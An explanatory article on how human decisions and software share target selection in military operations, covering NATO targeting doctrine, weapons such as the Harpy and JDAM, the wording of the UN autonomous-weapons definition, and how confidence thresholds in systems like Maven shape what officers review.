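# Human judgement and machine recommendation in military targeting decisions

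## What a hybrid targeting decision is

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack, in what order and by what means. Software now does part of that work. In some weapons, it finds the particular vehicle to hit. In headquarters, it sorts intelligence and proposes targets, which an officer then approves or rejects. Both kinds of attack involve a hybrid decision, in which a person's choices and the software's choices together determine the outcome.

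In an invented example, a sector of the front holds 200 vehicles. A pilot assigns a weapon an area containing eight of them: five self-propelled guns (artillery pieces that move on their own chassis), two civilian lorries and an ambulance. The pilot's orders permit attacks on self-propelled guns, so these are the target category. The weapon carries a target profile, the measurable features by which it recognises a member of that category, such as hull length or turret shape. It flies to the area, compares its sensor readings with the profile, and selects one vehicle and an aim point, the exact place on the vehicle that it is meant to hit. The pilot did not choose that vehicle, but the pilot's choice of area kept the 192 vehicles outside the area safe from this weapon, provided the weapon stayed within it.

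In the reverse case, software scans imagery and radio signals from the same sector, narrows 200 vehicles to one, and nominates it as a self-propelled gun. An officer then looks at the nomination and approves a strike, and a crew fires a guided round at the coordinates. If the vehicle turns out to be the ambulance in either case, neither "the person" nor "the program" is an adequate answer to the question of who decided to hit it.

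### The targeting cycle

Both cases are parts of a longer process. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out the process in phases. Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) describes how it works in practice, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners.

Deliberate targeting deals with targets that the force already knows exist and has time to plan against. It begins with guidance from the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, which approves broad target sets such as air defences or ground forces, and from the commander, who turns the campaign's aims into tasks. In target development, analysts identify and locate an object, describe it and work out what it does for the enemy. In validation, staff check that attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement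 (the orders that limit when the force may fire), and that the sources of the information about it are credible. Planners match a weapon to each validated target and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. The commander approves a prioritised list, which NATO treats as a "formal order" to attack what is on it. After approval, units plan and fly the mission, and staff then assess the result. Ekelhof adds that the phases overlap in practice and that staff often go back to an earlier one.

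The last check, made just before the attack, is positive identification. This means recognising the object from its observed characteristics, by eye or by sensor, with reasonable certainty that it is a valid military objective. NATO gives it two components, function and location. The check is needed even when the file on a gun is complete and accurate, because the gun may have moved overnight and an ambulance may have parked in its place.

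Targets such as guns can move, so armed forces also need dynamic targeting, for targets that they did not detect, locate or select in time for the deliberate process. It has six steps. Sensors detect something of interest (find), and staff establish what and where it is and how long the chance to attack it will last (fix). They keep it and any civilians around it under observation (track), then clear the remaining restrictions, choose the weapon and obtain final approval (target). Forces then attack (engage) and judge whether the attack worked (assess). *The Current Targeting Process* (Pratzner, 2016) described the American and NATO versions as identical, but NATO has since added a step, "exploit", before the assessment. Forces also follow these steps when they carry out many planned attacks, which is perhaps why the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) stresses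 that dynamic targeting is a process and not a type of mission.

Working quickly can leave planners with less detail about a dynamic target by the time of the attack, according to American joint doctrine cited in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). Commanders save some time by deciding in advance about types of object. In a sample table in the NATO manual, the row for a loaded Scud missile launcher reserves approval to the joint force commander and requires units to attack immediately, with anything available, if such a launcher comes within range of NATO forces or key infrastructure. The person who fills in that row is deciding about launchers that nobody has yet seen. People were delegating the choice of the particular object to other people long before software could make it.

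Sari describes the whole process as a series of filters. Political, operational, legal and intelligence criteria each remove some candidates, until few enough remain to attack. On this account, target selection is the staged narrowing of possible targets to the one attacked, rather than any single moment in it. Ekelhof reaches a similar view from the practitioners' side. She writes that public argument about autonomous weapons concentrates on the execution phase, although much of the selecting happens during target development, well before anybody releases a weapon. Lawyers and diplomats still dispute how much of the narrowing the word "select" covers. On Sari's description, the two vehicle cases each show only the last few filters. Sari thinks a machine could in principle take over any one activity in the process, but he finds no existing system that automates them all.

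### Who does what

Analysts supply most of the facts. They find and characterise objects, and intelligence staff check the accuracy of the material before validation. According to Ekelhof, intelligence personnel perform roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, which helps to explain why software was first introduced in that part of the process.

A legal adviser reviews targets against the law and the limits on the commander's authority, and may ask for more intelligence for that review, but does not make the decision. In NATO's system, commanders are responsible for targeting. They hear the staff's case at a board attended by legal and political advisers and representatives of the land, sea, air and special forces. They then approve the target, reject it or suspend it for lack of intelligence. The power to approve an attack, which NATO calls target engagement authority, can be delegated down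 the chain of command where the rules allow.

The operator is the person who operates the weapon or platform. Even after a superior approves an attack, the operator must apply the law themselves, using the facts they have and those they should reasonably have obtained, and must cancel or suspend the attack if the target proves not to be a military objective. In the running example, the pilot is an operator. The approving officer in the mirror case has the commander's role and exercises delegated authority.

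Calculation was an accepted part of this scheme well before the present interest in artificial intelligence. Staff already used computer programs to estimate collateral damage when Ekelhof wrote. NATO instructs that such estimates should "aid and not replace the judgement of the commander". It is less clear whether a person can follow that instruction when the calculation covers the identity of the target as well as the size of the blast.

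### Software that advises and weapons that choose

A decision-support system is software that produces assessments, rankings or recommendations for people and applies no force itself. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s; the early ones used elaborate decision trees, whereas developers now train many of them on data. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) notes that these systems may describe a situation, forecast how it will develop or recommend an action. One of these functions can include another. In the mirror case, the officer receives a recommendation to strike that contains a description (this vehicle is a self-propelled gun), and anyone who approves the recommendation has normally accepted the description.

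An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. This wording is close to the US Department of Defense definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Sari presents that definition alongside a similar one from the International Committee of the Red Cross and one from the chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons, whose June 2026 text uses "identify, select, and engage". None of these definitions requires artificial intelligence, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

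Autonomous weapons apply force themselves, while decision-support systems inform the people who do. If an autonomous weapon mistakes an ambulance for a gun, it hits the ambulance unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, it causes no harm until a person believes it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk direct and the second indirect. They also note that autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase of the targeting cycle, whereas decision-support systems can be used in almost any phase.

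The separation is real, but the same machine can fall on either side of it depending on its settings. The American Patriot air-defence missile system, Blanchard and Bruun's example, has a manual mode, in which the operator must engage the target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it alone. Sari holds that at least one layer of human decision always stands between a decision-support system and the use of force. The two positions are compatible if the definitions classify how a machine is used rather than the machine itself. The presence of a human layer also does not show how much the human decides. Sari observes that automation may leave the operator little to do but confirm, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong.

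American policy has a further category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds the second phrase unclear, since a target group is officially just a "discrete group of potential targets". In the example of the pilot's eight vehicles, the weapon looks semi-autonomous if the pilot saw them on a screen, took them for an artillery battery and assigned them as a group. It looks autonomous if the pilot assigned a patch of ground where they happened to be standing, even though the vehicles, the software and the hit may be the same.

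### In the loop and on the loop

Much of the public discussion uses only three terms. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until that person acts. A person is "on the loop" if the weapon can attack by itself while the person supervises and can stop it. If neither is true, the person is "out of the loop".

"Human in the loop" and "human on the loop" are not official American terms. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out, of the directive then in force, that US defence policy never used the phrase "human in the loop" and did not require one. The 2023 directive counts a weapon as autonomous even when a person is on the loop, supervising it and able to override it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the official categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging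 targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

The trouble with the loop labels is that they record when a person can consent or object, and leave out what the person brings to the outcome. The officer in the mirror case is in the loop in the strictest sense. Suppose this officer has ten seconds, a dot on a map and a confidence score. The approval supplies permission and very little else. Now suppose the officer calls up the video, sees a red cross on the roof and refuses. The label has not changed, though in the second version the person's judgement settled the matter. The pilot, by contrast, may be out of the loop from the moment of release, and still chose the place and the time and excluded 192 vehicles out of 200. (That number is a crude measure. It does not show whether the pilot had reason to exclude those and keep these.)

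People can also consent so early that the labels hardly apply. Ekelhof describes aircraft electronics that respond to jamming by releasing chaff and flares to confuse incoming missiles. The crew's only part is to flick a "consent" switch at the start of the mission. The system would do nothing if they didn't, but when they flick the switch they know nothing about the particular threat that will set it off.

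### What the law demands of an attack

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, has three rules that apply to targeting decisions. Distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to avoid or reduce civilian harm, including verifying the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

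An object's place on a target list does not satisfy these rules by itself; NATO tells its staffs that a legal assessment must come before any engagement. States also disagree about hard cases, such as when nobody can tell whether one of the two lorries is carrying shells. The NATO manual contains a presumption that, in case of doubt, an object normally used for civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption.

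The rules are hard to apply to the pilot's eight vehicles because the decision is hybrid. Distinction protects the ambulance, and the lorries too if they are what they seem. The pilot can respect that by approving only guns as targets, but whether the weapon hits a gun depends on its target profile and sensors. Proportionality is harder to apply, because the expected harm depends on which gun is attacked. One gun may stand alone in a field while another has a lorry and its driver ten metres away. The pilot knows the area but not which gun the weapon will pick. The software picks the gun, but its profile of hull lengths and turret shapes contains nothing about the driver, so each has only part of what is needed to judge proportionality. Which parts of such a decision can be assigned to the person, which to the software, and which to neither alone?

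## How a person and a weapon share the selection of a target

In the running example, the pilot chose an area and a type of vehicle, and the weapon chose the individual vehicle. Other weapons divide the work differently. There are five choices to make: the target category (self-propelled guns in the example), the area in which the weapon may attack, the individual object inside that area, the aim point on the object, and the moment when the aircraft releases the weapon. Machines have timed the release of bombs since the Second World War. People still name the category for every weapon described here, although software has begun to shape what the category covers in practice.

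### The moment of release

The Norden bombsight, which American bombers carried in the Second World War, was a mechanical computer with a telescope attached. The bombardier entered the altitude, the airspeed and figures for how the bomb would fall. He then found the target through the telescope and turned two knobs until the crosshairs stayed on it. His adjustments gave the mechanism the aircraft's speed over the ground and its sideways drift in the wind. The mechanism used these to work out the angle at which the bombs had to leave, and released them when the line of sight to the target reached that angle. It also steered the aircraft during the bombing run, through a link to the autopilot.

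A bomb released one second late from an aircraft flying at 90 metres per second lands about 90 metres too far forward. The Norden bombsight timed the release, but officers had picked the target before take-off and the bombardier had found it, so the sight had no candidate targets to compare. Many crews dropped their bombs when they saw the lead aircraft drop, without using a sight of their own.

Modern aircraft do the same calculation electronically, many times a second. In one common mode, the pilot marks a point on the ground and holds down the release button to give consent, and the computer releases the bomb when its predicted point of impact reaches the mark. In another mode, the computer does much the same calculation but only displays the predicted point of impact, and the pilot chooses when to release the bomb by pressing the button as that point crosses the target.

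American policy does not treat this difference as one of target selection. The US directive on autonomy in weapons includes "timing of when to fire" among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may automate, provided an operator still selects the targets. That seems right for a delay of a few seconds, but less obviously so when the weapon can wait for hours, because the choice of moment then also affects who is near the target. For example, a gun that stands alone at noon may have a lorry beside it at two o'clock.

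### Fixed coordinates and radar signals

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is an American kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. Planners or the aircrew load a set of coordinates. After release, satellite navigation and motion sensors track the bomb's position, and movable fins steer it to those coordinates. In its basic form it has no sensor to detect the target, so Sari classes it among weapons with no capability to select targets. If one of the five guns has driven off and the ambulance has parked in its place, the bomb will hit the ambulance. People choose the category, the object and the aim point, and the bomb cannot correct a mistake in those choices or adjust to any change after they are made.

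The American AGM-88 HARM, an anti-radiation missile, uses a receiver to detect radar transmissions and steers towards their source. When a pilot fires it at a particular air-defence radar, the pilot has chosen the target, but the missile determines the aim point by following the signal. In Sari's account, such a missile refines the point of impact on a target that the operator has already selected, and does not choose between candidate targets.

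Some homing weapons find their target only after launch, and whether such a weapon selects the target itself depends on how the operator fires it. The United States told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in September 2025 that an operator generally fires such a weapon when he expects it to find and lock on to the target he intends to strike. But if three radars of the same type are transmitting and the missile could pick up any of them, the operator has in effect chosen a category of target. Sari accepts in a footnote that a weapon counts among the systems that select targets once its release settings are wide enough for the seeker to acquire any member of a class within a search area.

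### Weapons that find the object

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Like the HARM, it homes on radar, but its operators need not know of any particular radar. They assign an area and load a library of hostile radar signatures, which is the target profile. After launch, as Sari describes it, the Harpy searches for transmissions, compares each one with the library, and attacks a match without human confirmation. It dives on the radar and destroys itself.

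The operators have therefore chosen the category and the area. The Harpy chooses the object, the aim point and the moment of the dive. If nobody switches on a matching radar, it attacks nothing, so an enemy crew's decision to transmit also helps to determine the outcome. If two matching radars are transmitting, it may have to rank them, a task that Sari lists among those such a system may need to perform. (How the legal duty to verify a target divides over a weapon like this is a question for a later section.)

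The SPICE-250, a gliding bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael, falls between the HARM and the Harpy in how much of the selection it leaves to a person. Its camera and onboard computer can recognise a type of target from features that the software learned before the mission. In Rafael's 2019 description, the pilot selects a target by type from a stored bank and allocates a target to each bomb. The bomb then flies to the area using its motion sensors, finds the assigned target by automatic recognition, and homes in on it, either alone or with a person watching the picture.

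The pilot assigns the target and the software recognises it. Whether the weapon also selects a target depends on what the assignment contains. Suppose the pilot assigns the gun at the north end of a field, and the gun has moved thirty metres. A bomb that recognises it in its new position has corrected for movement. Now suppose that gun has left and another of the same model stands thirty metres away. Software that recognises types may accept the second gun, and the bomb will then hit a gun that the pilot never assigned. The software does the same thing in both attacks, because it searches for a type of gun near a given place and finds one.

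### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces widely use a cheaper division of labour. A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. Jamming often breaks the radio link close to the target, and hills and buildings can block the signal as the drone descends, so terminal guidance takes over for the last stretch. The pilot places a frame around a vehicle on the screen and confirms the lock. The onboard computer then finds the framed patch in each new picture and steers to keep it centred, even if the pilot's screen has gone blank.

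With a simple tracker, the pilot still chooses the category, the area, the object and the moment of lock, and roughly sets the aim point by positioning the frame. The computer steers. It can switch to another object by accident if smoke covers the vehicle and the tracker picks up a similar patch on the lorry next to it. Some versions add image recognition, which marks vehicles on the screen and offers them for the pilot to lock, so the pilot's choice may start from a shortlist the software made.

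The best-known figures for how well this works come from Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Washington research institute CSIS. She reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and that one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine. The second comparison adds little independent support because the number of drones needed follows from the success rate. At a 12 per cent success rate, for example, a hit takes about eight drones on average.

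Some improvement is plausible because the technique addresses a known cause of failure. The exact figures are less reliable, since they are broad ranges from a war rather than results of a controlled trial, and they depend heavily on which flights are counted. If the low rate includes drones lost to jamming on the way, while the high rate includes only drones that came close enough for a lock, much of the gain comes from that difference in counting. A hit rate also doesn't measure whether the pilot chose the right target, so a drone that strikes an ambulance the pilot locked onto counts as a success.

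Later reporting describes more ambitious systems but gives few details about how the person and the weapon divide the work. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) relays press reports that Russia and Ukraine are testing fleets of autonomous drones. A News cautions that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. Footage of the final seconds can look identical whether the pilot framed the vehicle for the drone to track or the drone found it itself.

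### Area and category

No weapon described so far sets the outer limits of its own area. The Harpy chooses its path within limits that people set. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended ships against missiles since 1980, is slightly unusual because its area moves with the ship. It searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. It covers whatever comes within range, so the captain sets its area by deciding where to sail.

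Software at headquarters comes closer to choosing an area. According to Sari, the Pentagon's Project Maven uses image recognition to mark objects in video and satellite pictures for analysts. These marks can direct attention to one valley rather than another, but a person still has to send the weapon there.

Sari reports a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own target sets, because people tell them what kind of thing to look for. People do name the category, but the weapon responds only to the profile. For the Harpy, engineers can list the radar signatures one by one. With a trained image recogniser, nobody writes the features down; the software derives them from examples, so training partly decides what falls into the category a person chose. If most of the example pictures of guns show a raised barrel, the recogniser may treat a lorry carrying a crane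 as a gun, even though the pilot's order reads "self-propelled guns".

Some categories also suit advance decisions better than others. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) separates objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from objects that become military through their use, purpose or location. Its example of the second group is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to carrying civilians before the strike. A tank remains a military type of object throughout the weapon's search, but the bus may change status without changing its appearance, so a camera could not detect the change. Earlier UN drafts would have limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. The July 2026 draft dropped that limit, and the ICRC asked states to restore it.

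### Sari's three configurations

Sari divides the range of weapons above into three configurations. In one, the weapon carries out the entire selection process, from discovering possible targets through development and formal validation to the final check before the attack. He considers this unrealistic at present because a deployed weapon would need computing power close to that of an intelligence centre, live access to the wider intelligence picture, and the ability to judge whether a source is credible.

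The most often cited example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition reportedly used against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020. A UN panel of experts said it had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari replies that even if the panel's account is right, nothing shows that the weapon itself carried out target development, quality control and validation. A weapon that finds an object by itself can still rely on people for most of the work that made the object a target.

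At the other end, a person has already selected a unique target and the weapon only engages it. The JDAM belongs here, and so does the HARM when a pilot fires it at a known radar. Sari adds mines and booby-traps, arguing that they typically apply no discriminating criteria and only react to whoever sets them off. This is not quite true of many anti-vehicle mines, which will not explode under a person's weight. The pressure they need is a crude target profile with a single feature, although they do not search for targets or compare candidates.

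The configuration that matters most in practice lies between these ends: a person chooses a category and the weapon finds members of it. Sari illustrates this with the Harpy, which scans for matches and attacks when it finds one, with the match itself counting as approval. The pilot's weapon in the running example works the same way.

Sari nonetheless holds that selection is never fully automated, even with the Harpy. In practice, the military narrows down possible targets in stages, and several of these come before anyone activates the weapon. People approve a set of targets, choose the category, set the criteria for belonging to it and build the target profile. The weapon completes the selection by finding a match for that profile. The Harpy's selection can be called fully automatic if "selection" covers only what happens after launch, but in Sari's view that definition ignores a critical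 human contribution.

The argument usefully corrects talk of machines that decide everything, but it proves less than it may seem to. Earlier human choices do not make a later step any less automatic. People call a washing machine automatic even though somebody chose the programme and loaded the clothes. Likewise, a weapon of the Harpy type still selects one gun rather than another.

Sari's argument also has a weak step, the inference that humans necessarily build the profile because it is built before deployment. Software can do this work before a launch too. In a trained recogniser, for example, the learning algorithm derives much of the profile. Sari's conclusion holds for existing systems as long as people choose the category and decide what the software should learn from, but armed forces could arrange the work differently.

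### "Identify", "select" and "engage"

States have tried for more than a decade to turn this range into a definition, and have argued mostly about three verbs. There has been little disagreement over "engage", which means to apply force to the target. Sari documents how the other two have been added to and dropped from the drafts.

| Date and source | What the system does without a person | Effect of the wording |
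|---|---|---|
| 2015, ICRC | Select and attack | "Select" includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking |
| 2019, UN expert group | Identification, selection or engagement | Any one function may be enough |
| August 2024, Chair's draft | Identify, select and engage, or support these tasks | Could reach supporting software |
| November 2024, Chair's draft | Identify and/or select, and engage | Engagement plus either of the others |
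| May 2025, Chair's draft | Select and engage | "Select" again includes identifying |
| December 2025, Chair's draft | Identify, select and engage | All three required |
| June 2026, Chair's draft | Identify, select and engage | Adds an exclusion for targets that personnel determine |

"Identify" was the harder word because delegations meant different things by it. Sari counts at least five uses. A weapon over the pilot's area might identify a vehicle by detecting that something is there, by matching it to the profile of a gun, or by confirming that it is the specific gun somebody picked earlier. People also used the word for building the profile before launch, and for the legal conclusion that the object is a military objective. Detecting an object and matching it to a profile does not settle that legal question. A state that takes "identify" in the legal sense will therefore count far fewer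 weapons as autonomous than one that takes it to mean profile-matching.

Delegations came close to settling the matter in September 2025. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that they spent the session's final day on new wording from the ICRC, which defined identification as scanning an environment and matching a person or object against a predetermined profile. In December, the Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, restored the verb "identify" but left out the definition. The verb also appears without that definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the running draft he revised between sessions.

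Sari concludes that if identifying is a separate function, selecting can mean only the choice itself, the commitment to one course of action over others. One treaty rule uses "select" in this sense: when several military objectives would give a similar advantage, the attacker must select the one whose attack endangers civilians least. But narrowing each verb makes it easier for a system to fall outside a definition that requires all three. If an officer has to press "confirm" on every gun the software finds, a state can argue that the officer, not the software, selects the targets.

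Sari would deal with this by returning to "select and engage", with selecting defined broadly enough to include identifying. He is right that the functions cannot be cleanly separated. A person who makes the final choice among vehicles identified by a machine is preselecting targets for the weapon, and a machine that "chooses" among vehicles which people have fully identified, by rules that people wrote, does little more than apply their instructions. His proposal does not quite remove the problem of the officer, though. The definition would still depend on whether a human intervened after activation, and pressing "confirm" is an intervention, however little thought went into it.

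The June 2026 draft tries to draw the line differently. Paragraph 1 covers a combination of weapons and other components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operating it. Under paragraph 1A, a system is not excluded merely because a person determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but it is excluded when the personnel involved determine "the specific target or group of targets to be engaged by the system". The definition therefore includes the Harpy but not a HARM fired at a known radar.

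This resembles the American category of semi-autonomous weapons, whose definition refers to "specific target groups". The Congressional Research Service (2026) places "fire and forget" missiles in that category. In March, several delegations worried that the UN text would cover those missiles. The exclusion entered the draft during that session and at first applied where a person "chooses the specific target(s)". By June, "target(s)" had become "target or group of targets". The change matters because a person can determine a group without considering each target in it, which the earlier wording did not allow.

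Drafting continued after June. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft final report dated 7 July, further suggestions from the Chair on the defining paragraph on 31 August, and a revised draft on 3 September. In den Bosch told diplomats the following week that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The definition, now paragraph 25, kept the three verbs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticises Russia and the United States for weakening other parts of the text, but counts the definition among its positive elements.

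Before the adoption, In den Bosch read out the understandings on which the group had worked, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record. He explained that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The UN text differs here from the American one, which depends on what the weapon is "intended" to do. Under the directive, a missile that could hunt for any radar, but that a pilot fires at one known radar, is semi-autonomous. Under paragraph 25, the same missile has the capability described in the opening words, and it falls outside the definition only if the exclusion applies to that particular attack. In den Bosch wanted states to read the opening and the exclusion together, which leaves room to argue about weapons that can work either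 way.

He also explained that the phrase "specific group of targets" refers to a group that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation they identified. It does not cover a category within which the system determines the objects. No delegation objected at that point, but Turkey put on record that it regarded the paragraph as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. In November, states renewed the group's mandate for 2027 and 2028, according to A News, so the wording may change again.

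### When eight vehicles are a group

Nobody could lawfully order an attack on the lorries or the ambulance in the pilot's area, so the five guns are the only group that could be a target.

The exclusion applies if the pilot marks the five guns on live video as one battery and sends a weapon to destroy any one of them, because the guns then fit In den Bosch's example of a formation. It does not apply if the pilot gives the weapon only the area and the profile of a gun, because that is a category.

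One way to tell whether the pilot has determined a group, or a category and a place, is to ask what the weapon would do if a sixth gun drove into the area after the pilot's decision. The pilot has determined a group if the weapon would not attack the sixth gun because it is tracking the five marked vehicles, and a category and a place if it would attack the sixth as readily as the others. Software that identifies targets only by hull length and turret shape cannot confine a weapon to a group, because the sixth gun has the same hull and turret as the rest.

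Circumstances can still limit what the weapon selects. If it arrives forty seconds after the pilot looked, and its camera covers only the field where the guns stand, a sixth gun is unlikely to appear. The US directive allows for this by classing homing munitions as semi-autonomous where operators rely on tactics and procedures to maximise the probability that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. If the same weapon has two hours and a search area ten kilometres wide, the pilot's earlier look at the battery guarantees very little. Neither the directive nor the UN draft gives a figure for the maximum time or width. Applying the exclusion therefore requires knowing how the crew used the weapon as well as its specifications.

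"Formation" can also mean units of very different sizes. A battery of five guns in one field is a formation, and so is a brigade with hundreds of vehicles spread over twenty kilometres. Staff may have identified the brigade with complete confidence without knowing where most of its vehicles are. If they send weapons to attack "the brigade", each weapon has to determine which vehicles belong to the brigade, and hull length will not distinguish them from a neighbouring unit's vehicles or from captured vehicles in other hands. In den Bosch's explanation supports treating this as a category, since the system determines the objects, but his example of a formation, taken alone, would support the opposite answer. The explanation is the better guide, because if the example were followed, a commander could bring almost any search within the exclusion by naming a large enough unit.

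The pilot may also mistake the two lorries for ammunition carriers and mark seven vehicles as the battery. A person has still determined the group, so the exclusion applies even if the weapon then hits a lorry. The definition covers who determined the target, while whether that person had good grounds falls under the duty of verification. Even when the pilot is right about all five guns, the weapon selects which one to hit. It may select the gun that stands alone or the one with a driver ten metres away, and under the definition either target counts as the pilot's choice.

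## What a targeting recommendation settles before a person sees it

Suppose software nominates one vehicle from a sector of 200, and an officer approves a strike on it. The other 199 dropped out before the nomination reached the officer. Sensors missed some of them, and others scored below a threshold that someone set months earlier. The officer can reject the nomination but may have no way to see what the software left out.

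### Feeds, detection and matching

A recommendation begins with data feeds such as drone video, satellite radar images and intercepted signals. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East, Central Command, used 179 feeds in its version of the Maven Smart System, the American military's main targeting software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites the journalist Katrina Manson for that count. Commanders decide where the drones fly and engineers decide which feeds to connect, days or years before an officer sees the recommendation. If no sensor has detected a gun under some trees, the software cannot recommend it as a target. The data may also miss a family sheltering next to a recommended target, which is worse because the strike could hit them.

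In the next step, detection, a computer-vision model that developers have already trained marks possible targets in the new pictures. Maven draws a yellow box around each one. An analyst who looks only at the boxes will miss any object the model missed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army developed the system, reports that soldiers who used Maven in exercises recalled the algorithm doing worse when the weather changed. They had the developers improve it.

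The earliest models did much worse than that. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) puts their detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. As reported, the figures do not separate objects the models missed from boxes they drew around the wrong things.

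A bounding box shows only that something is there. The software still has to match the object to the target profile, which developers and analysts set before the search began. When the possible target is a person, the evidence may be an intercepted conversation, possibly translated by software. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, gave an example from Gaza in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, citing an Associated Press investigation. A language model confused a word for "payment" with "payload", and people were put on a target list as a result, though in this case someone caught the mistake.

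Khlaaf argues more broadly that armed forces chain several algorithms together, so that each one works on the output of the one before. Suppose a nomination depends on three steps, each right 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing later corrects them, all three steps are right only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). An officer cannot tell from the final label which step was weak.

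### Moving the threshold

Matching gives each vehicle a score, say between 0 and 1, for how closely it fits the profile of a self-propelled gun. The confidence threshold is the lowest score that puts a vehicle on the list. Suppose 20 of the sector's 200 vehicles are guns. Eight of the guns score 0.90 or more, six between 0.75 and 0.90, four between 0.50 and 0.75, and two lower. Of the 180 other vehicles, one scores 0.90 or more, five between 0.75 and 0.90, and 20 between 0.50 and 0.75. The officer has one hour to review the vehicles on the list.

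| Threshold | Vehicles on the list | Guns on the list | Other vehicles on the list | Guns left off | Time to review each vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 12 | 6 min 40 s |
| 0.75 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 3 min |
| 0.50 | 44 | 18 | 26 | 2 | 1 min 22 s |

The vehicles, pictures and scores are the same in every row. Suppose the ambulance, which the drone filmed from a bad angle, scores 0.78. The officer never sees it at a threshold of 0.90, but at 0.75 it reaches the officer, who has three minutes to recognise it as an ambulance. Whoever lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.50 adds ten guns to the list and exposes 25 more vehicles that are not guns to possible attack, without having looked at any of them. This also cuts the review time for each vehicle by about four-fifths.

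No setting is correct for every situation. At a setting of 0.90, 12 guns stay off the list and can keep firing, perhaps at a town. Whoever chooses the setting must weigh that danger against the danger to the lorries and the ambulance. This is a military and legal judgement, even when an engineer makes it while configuring the software.

In this example, six of the 11 vehicles that score between 0.75 and 0.90 are guns, or about 55 per cent, so a score of 0.80 does not mean an 80 per cent chance that the vehicle is a gun. That share depends on how many guns are in the sector. If all 20 guns drive away overnight and the other 180 vehicles stay, a threshold of 0.75 still produces a list of six targets, none of which is a gun.

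### Ranking, weapons and the screen

Ranking matters most when the list is longer than the staff have time to review. A commander might want enemy guns that can reach friendly troops at the top, and developers turn that priority into a formula. If the list has 20 vehicles and the officer gets through 12, the last eight drop out even though nobody rejected them.

The software may then pair the target with a weapon. CSIS describes a Maven algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft or other units that could carry out a strike, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. Al Jazeera's *Can AI systems make moral decisions in war?* describes recommendations based on proximity and suitability. This pairing can greatly affect the risk to people near the target. Suppose an aircraft ten minutes away carries a 500-kilogram bomb, and a drone forty minutes away carries a 50-kilogram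 warhead. A ranking by time alone puts the aircraft first, although a lorry driver near the target might survive the smaller warhead. The officer can still choose the drone if it is among the options on the screen.

The design of the display determines what else the officer sees. According to Al Jazeera, a target in Maven carries its coordinates, intelligence sources, risk assessments and legal sign-offs from stage to stage, so a reviewer with time may have plenty to check. But Probasco notes that the system also restricts data and adapts its interface to each user's role or clearance. For example, an analyst might see the intercept that drew attention to a vehicle while the approving officer sees only the vehicle.

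In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an army artillery targeter who started out sceptical but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged the targets. One man's account cannot show how common this habit is, and experiments on how people treat recommendations are better evidence for that.

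### The Maven Smart System

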